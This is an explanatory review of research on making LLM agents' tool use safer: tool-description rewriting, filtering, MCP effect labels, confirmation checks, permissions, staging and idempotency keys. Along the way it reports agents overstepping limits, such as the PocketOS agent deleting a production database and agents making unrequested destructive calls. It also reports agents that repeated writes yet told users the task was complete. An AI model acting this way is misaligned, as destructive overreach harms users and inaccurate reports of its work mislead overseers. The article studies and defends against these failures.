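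In a catalog of 500 tools, the method changed 55 descriptions. Ghoshal and colleagues also identified 37 groups of easily confused tools, whose names begin alike. Descriptions became less similar to each other in only six of these groups. Of the 55 changes, 28 explain how to format an argument, and at most 17 state a preference, rule out a use or point to another tool.

Even so, the agents chose the right tool more often. The middle results column is for GEPA, an earlier method that rewrites only the general instructions.

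| Model and catalog size | Original text | New instructions | New instructions and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 500 tools | 63.8% | 73.3% | 75.3% |
| o3-mini, 500 tools | 70.8% | 73.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5, 500 tools | 73.0% | 77.2% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, 1,000 tools | 61.1% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| o3-mini, 1,000 tools | 58.9% | 70.1% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5, 1,000 tools | 67.7% | 75.1% | 78.7% |

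JTPRO scored 1.4 to 5.1 points higher than GEPA. The test had only 121 requests, so the smallest difference amounts to fewer than two requests. With 1,000 tools, better instructions alone produced at least two thirds of the improvement.

Some of the gain may also come from learning which of several similar tools the benchmark scores as correct. In one case, two tools both listed countries, and the new descriptions reserved one of them for requests about investing. A rule like this raises the score even if the user would get much the same list from either tool. Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested trained search models.

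On a second catalog, with 124 business tools, GPT-5 chose the right tool about 94% of the time without JTPRO. JTPRO raised this to 96% or 97%, slightly below GEPA's result. It mainly improved the arguments, and the share of fully correct calls rose from about 70% to 85%. Ghoshal and colleagues compared the calls with a reference without running them, so their results don't show whether the rewritten text prevents the most harmful confusions.

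### Showing one tool at a time

A filter can hide plausible but wrong tools from the model. Suresh Babu and Iyer's algorithm, Causal Minimal Tool Filtering, uses a short contract for each tool that lists what the tool requires and produces. Before every call, it finds the shortest sequence of tools from the current state to the goal and shows the model only the first tool in that sequence.

For the request "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM", it works like this:

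1. The agent has a date, a description of the event and a new time. The goal, "event updated", is not yet in this set, so the filter looks for a path to it.
2. Two tools can run now. `search_events` would add the event's identifier, and `create_event` would add a new event. Neither reaches the goal.
3. The filter extends both paths by one more call. With the identifier, `update_event` can run, and it produces "event updated". The shortest path is therefore `search_events` followed by `update_event`.
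4. The model sees only `search_events`, fills in its arguments and calls it.
5. The filter searches again from the new state. A single call now reaches the goal, so the model sees only `update_event`. Although `delete_event` could run too, it isn't on the shortest path, and the model never sees it.
6. After the update, the goal is in the set and the filter shows no more tools.

The shortest path isn't always the safest. A more general version of the filter picks the path *π* with the lowest score

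score(*π*) = Σ *c*<sub>*i*</sub> + *λ* Σ *r*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the cost of each tool on the path, *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is its risk, and *λ* sets how much risk matters. With a large *λ*, the filter accepts a longer path to avoid a risky tool. The experiments used only the length of the path.

Suresh Babu and Iyer compared six ways of choosing which tools from a catalog of 100 to show a model. They tested each method on 102 tasks with four models, for 2,448 runs in all.

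| What the model sees | Tools per step | Tasks completed | Wrong tools per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Top 5 by shared keywords | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Top 10 by shared keywords | 10 | 72% | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| Every tool that can run now | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| Every tool on the shortest path | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| Only the next tool on that path | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

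The filter cut token use by about 90%. A short list was not enough by itself, since the keyword lists and the list of executable tools did worse than the full catalog. Weaker models gained the most, with Claude 3.5 Haiku completing 48% of tasks when all the tools were visible and 94% with the filter. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task either way, so the filter mainly saved tokens.

However, when the model sees only one tool, the filter has already chosen it and the model only fills in the arguments. The result therefore shows that a planning algorithm can choose well when it has accurate information, not that models choose better from a good list. The information here was as good as possible because the contracts were synthetic, each task's goal was already stated in formal terms, and the tools returned prepared outputs.

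In practice, software has to turn the user's sentence into a formal goal, and it can repeat the original error when it does. If it reads "move" as "remove" and sets the goal to "event deleted", the filter will lead the model to `delete_event` and hide the tool that could have moved the appointment.

### Comparing filters on larger catalogs

In a larger comparison, *ToolMenuBench*, the same two researchers (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested the same six strategies with seven models, catalogs of 25, 100 and 250 tools, and several kinds of distractors, in 26,460 runs. The table shows the main setting, which mixes all the distractor kinds. A premature call is one made before its requirements are met. Risky tools include those that send, delete, share or pay, and each counts once for every step where it is visible to the model.

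| What the model sees | Tools per step | Tasks completed | Premature calls per task | Risky tools shown per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 125 | 32.1% | 0.04 | 206.87 |
| Top 5 by shared keywords | 4.8 | 22.1% | 0.87 | 7.22 |
| Top 10 by shared keywords | 9.5 | 22.4% | 0.63 | 13.43 |
| Every tool that can run now | 26.0 | 24.0% | 0 | 41.31 |
| Every tool on a path to the goal | 26.2 | 24.0% | 0 | 41.53 |
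| Only the next tool | 0.99 | 85.7% | 0 | 0.71 |

Showing only the next tool almost eliminated the model's exposure to risky tools. But exposure did not reliably predict how often models made premature calls. Models that saw the whole catalog made one in about one task in 25, while models shown five tools chosen by keyword search made almost one per task, despite seeing far fewer risky tools. A likely reason is that the search often left out the tool they needed, so they called a different one.

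The fifth strategy fell from 99% in the first study to 24% in the second. Its definition seems to have changed, since the first study showed the tools on one shortest path and the second showed tools that may appear on any valid path. Because the state only grows, almost any executable tool could appear on a valid path as a useless extra step. That would explain why the strategy's results nearly match those for showing every executable tool.

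The success rate with all tools visible also fell, from 83% to 32%, even though most of the models are newer. Both studies used simulated tools, so success rates may depend heavily on how the simulation treats a detour, and the filter's 54-point advantage may not hold for real services.

Filtering also worked better for some models than others. With only the next tool visible, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite completed every task, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 62.2%. Sonnet's failures probably didn't come from confusing tools, since it could see only one at a time. Babu and Iyer mention that models differ in how they format calls and how often they refuse.

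A less strict filter could leave the model some choice, for instance by showing all the read tools and adding a destructive tool only when the goal requires one. Suresh Babu and Iyer suggest adding recovery tools when a call fails or the state is uncertain.

### Effect labels

Filters and checks depend on information about what each tool does. MCP's optional labels can provide it by marking a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent or open-world (dealing with the outside world). But nothing enforces these labels, and Kovalenko and Redchych note that, under the specification, applications should not rely on them for security decisions.

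Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, measured how developers use the labels. On 27 July 2026 they requested tool lists from all 9,234 remote servers in the official MCP registry, without calling any tools. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set all four labels on every one, so the second column excludes that publisher.

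| | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one label | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four labels | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No labels | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| A meaningful value for "destructive" | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Labelled destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Most developers set the "destructive" label on read-only tools, where it has no meaning. Only about one tool in eight has a meaningful value for the label. Just 3.1% of tools are labelled destructive, far below the 21% that Waghmare and Sufi rated irreversible. The samples and definitions differ, but the gap suggests that many destructive tools lack the label.

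Even accurate labels may not change what a model does. Kovalenko and Redchych added them to the function descriptions in BFCL and ran eight models on 800 conversations each. Mean accuracy changed by less than one point for seven models and by 1.9 points for the eighth, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models (from 201 to 193 for Claude Haiku 5.5) and rose for the other five (from 256 to 301 for Qwen3-8B).

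The models had no instructions to use the labels, so telling them to ask before any call labelled destructive might still help. In Kovalenko and Redchych's earlier training experiment, adding tools' effects to their descriptions made little difference to whether models asked for confirmation before using new tools.

The labels may be more useful to the software around the model, which can act on them even if the model doesn't notice them. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study of repeated writes, provides some support. Li gave the software, but not the model, machine-readable information about each tool. The weakest of four models then completed 76% of tasks without a missing or repeated action, up from 59%. The other three models' rates changed by at most three percentage points.

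Software can rely on labels only if they exist and are correct. It could treat every unlabelled tool as destructive, but that would hold up calls to at least a quarter of the tools in the census, including harmless ones. A company can avoid this by testing and labelling its own tools.

### Checks before a change

Rather than checking every call, software can concentrate on those that change something. Cuadron and colleagues, who found that deviations in such calls were much more closely linked to failure than extra lookups, built a safeguard with three parts:

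- Before a state-changing call, a second model describes the call and its effects in plain language and asks the user to confirm it.
- The second model also inserts a short reminder of the relevant rules, because models tend to lose track of instructions in a long conversation.
- Software divides the conversation into blocks, summarizes them, and keeps only the ones most relevant to the user's latest message.

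The user gets a question roughly once every six steps. The airline customer, for example, would have had a chance to refuse before the agent wrongly cancelled the flight.

Cuadron and colleagues tested the safeguard on τ-Bench and on a corrected version of it. In the original, 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks left out necessary details, and some reference solutions broke the airline's rules. The table gives the share of tasks completed without and with the safeguard.

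| Tasks | Qwen3-Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, original | 49.3% → 63.3% | 45.3% → 62.6% | 51.3% → 56.0% |
| Shop, original | 64.3% → 71.6% | 77.1% → 76.5% | 73.3% → 78.3% |
| Airline, corrected | 58.5% → 78.2% | 78.9% → 82.0% | 72.1% → 80.3% |
| Shop, corrected | 66.9% → 77.7% | 81.4% → 83.0% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

Qwen3-Thinking improved in every row. The other two models each did slightly worse in one row, and several of their gains were also small. Each airline figure averages three runs of 50 tasks, so a difference of three points could easily be due to chance.

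A further test with Qwen3-Thinking tried the reminder and confirmation separately and together. On the corrected airline tasks, the reminder alone raised success from 58.0% to 68.0%, confirmation alone raised it to 68.7%, and the two together raised it to 78.7%. On the corrected shop tasks, each alone reached about 81%, but the two together reached only 77.7%. It therefore makes sense to try the reminder first, since it worked about as well as confirmation without asking the user anything.

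The confirmation results probably overstate what real users would achieve, because the customer was played by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which doesn't get tired of answering as a person would. Also, the agent's next action after the user's reply runs without another check. Cuadron and colleagues chose this to keep the agent from getting stuck in endless confirmations, but it means that if the user rejects a cancellation and the agent then proposes a different wrong change, that change goes through.

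### Permissions

Permissions can block a call without anyone judging whether that call is right. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the rights its task requires. A scheduling agent might be allowed to read, create and move events but not delete a calendar. *Progent*, a system that Kovalenko and Redchych cite, provides a language for writing such rules for each tool call.

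Limiting an agent's permissions can prevent the worst incidents. If the PocketOS agent had only had access to the staging environment, it could not have deleted the production database, whatever it concluded about the credentials. For a broad tool such as `execute_sql`, a rule based on the tool's name is too coarse, so the restriction should apply to the database account the tool uses, for example by making it read-only.

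But permissions can't stop an agent from misusing an operation it's allowed to perform. The scheduling agent may still create a second dentist appointment when it should have moved the first. Removing a tool can also lead an agent to call a destructive substitute, as xLAM-2-3B often did in CAREFUL-Bench. A company that withholds `update_event` should therefore check what the agent could call instead, and give the agent a way to report that it can't finish the task.

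### Holding changes back and undoing them

The user can still recover from a wrong call that gets past these checks if the change is easy to reverse. With soft deletion, a tool hides an item but keeps its data for a time, as an email program's trash folder does. The user can then undo a mistaken `delete_event`. This works only if the agent can't also empty the trash. Backups, such as the Dropbox versions that saved William Baude's notes, are likewise safest where the agent's credentials don't give it access.

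Staging goes further by delaying the real change until the whole task is known to work. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that books a trip on a budget of €1,500. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total is €100 over budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight. If the tools had offered price quotes, or reservations that expire unless confirmed, the agent could have added up the costs before paying.

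Some agent systems, including *Atomix* and *Cordon*, stage changes in this way. Their developers have to supply information about each tool, because MCP has no labels for whether a tool offers a reservation, an undo function or a way to check what happened. Staging is impossible when the agent has to act to learn something. An agent negotiating a price, for example, can't find out how the other side will respond without sending an offer.

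Undoing a call requires another call, which can also be wrong. Suppose a payment request times out and the agent, unsure whether the payment went through, issues a refund. If the payment never happened, the refund gives money away. Trofimov and Novikov therefore recommend establishing what happened first. A refund tool can do this itself by checking that the payment exists.

### Keys that stop repeated writes

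The same uncertainty leads agents to repeat calls. If a payment call times out, retrying it may pay twice, but giving up may leave the bill unpaid. Li studied this problem in 25,930 runs with nine recent models and six simulated services, including billing, email and social media.

When a write had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the write in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. When the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and in more than half of runs the models sent the request again and both requests went through.

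Li proves that no amount of checking can rule out a duplicate write. Suppose a request times out, and the service either never carries it out or does so after *δ* seconds. The change takes another *λ* seconds to become visible, and until then every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that always finishes the task in the first case has to resend the request within some time, *T* seconds. Because it can't tell the cases apart, it also resends in the second, and the write happens twice if *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*.

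Waiting helps if the delay has a known limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking completed 99% of tasks with every action done exactly once. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour did this in only 84% of tasks, and the average task took about 50 minutes.

A service can prevent repeated writes with idempotency keys, which are unique codes that agents attach to requests. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and returns the original result if the same key arrives again. When Li made keys available for every write, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with a repeated write fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining repeats came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they tried again, for instance by adding "-retry1". Software could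 prevent both errors by assigning one key to each intended action.

Other apparent safeguards made results worse. When software automatically resent failed requests without keys, the share of tasks with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. In another test, the software told the model it would check before any repeat. GPT-6 Sol then asked a human operator for help in 3% of runs with delayed requests, down from 12%, and its rate of repeated writes rose from 50% to 71%. The model apparently relied on a check that couldn't detect a request still on its way.

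Users would rarely have noticed the repeats. In 90% of the runs with a repeated write, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

Idempotency keys don't prevent an agent from choosing the wrong tool. If an agent calls `create_event` when it should have called `update_event`, the key only prevents retries from creating the unwanted appointment more than once.

### Effects that no recovery reaches

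Undoing a tool call doesn't undo what other people have already done in response. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent withdraws an offer after the supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal cancels the offer but doesn't reverse the supplier's actions.

An agent that has to take irreversible actions at several services may complete only some of them. For example, if it has to pay two companies and the system crashes after the first payment, it may be unable to make the second or reverse the first. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no software layered above the tools can guarantee that either both payments happen or neither does. The services have to cooperate, each preparing its payment and completing it only once the other is ready.

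The only protection against effects like these is to act before anyone else sees the change. An email tool could hold every message for a few minutes so that the user can stop a wrong one, but this helps only if the user notices the mistake in time.
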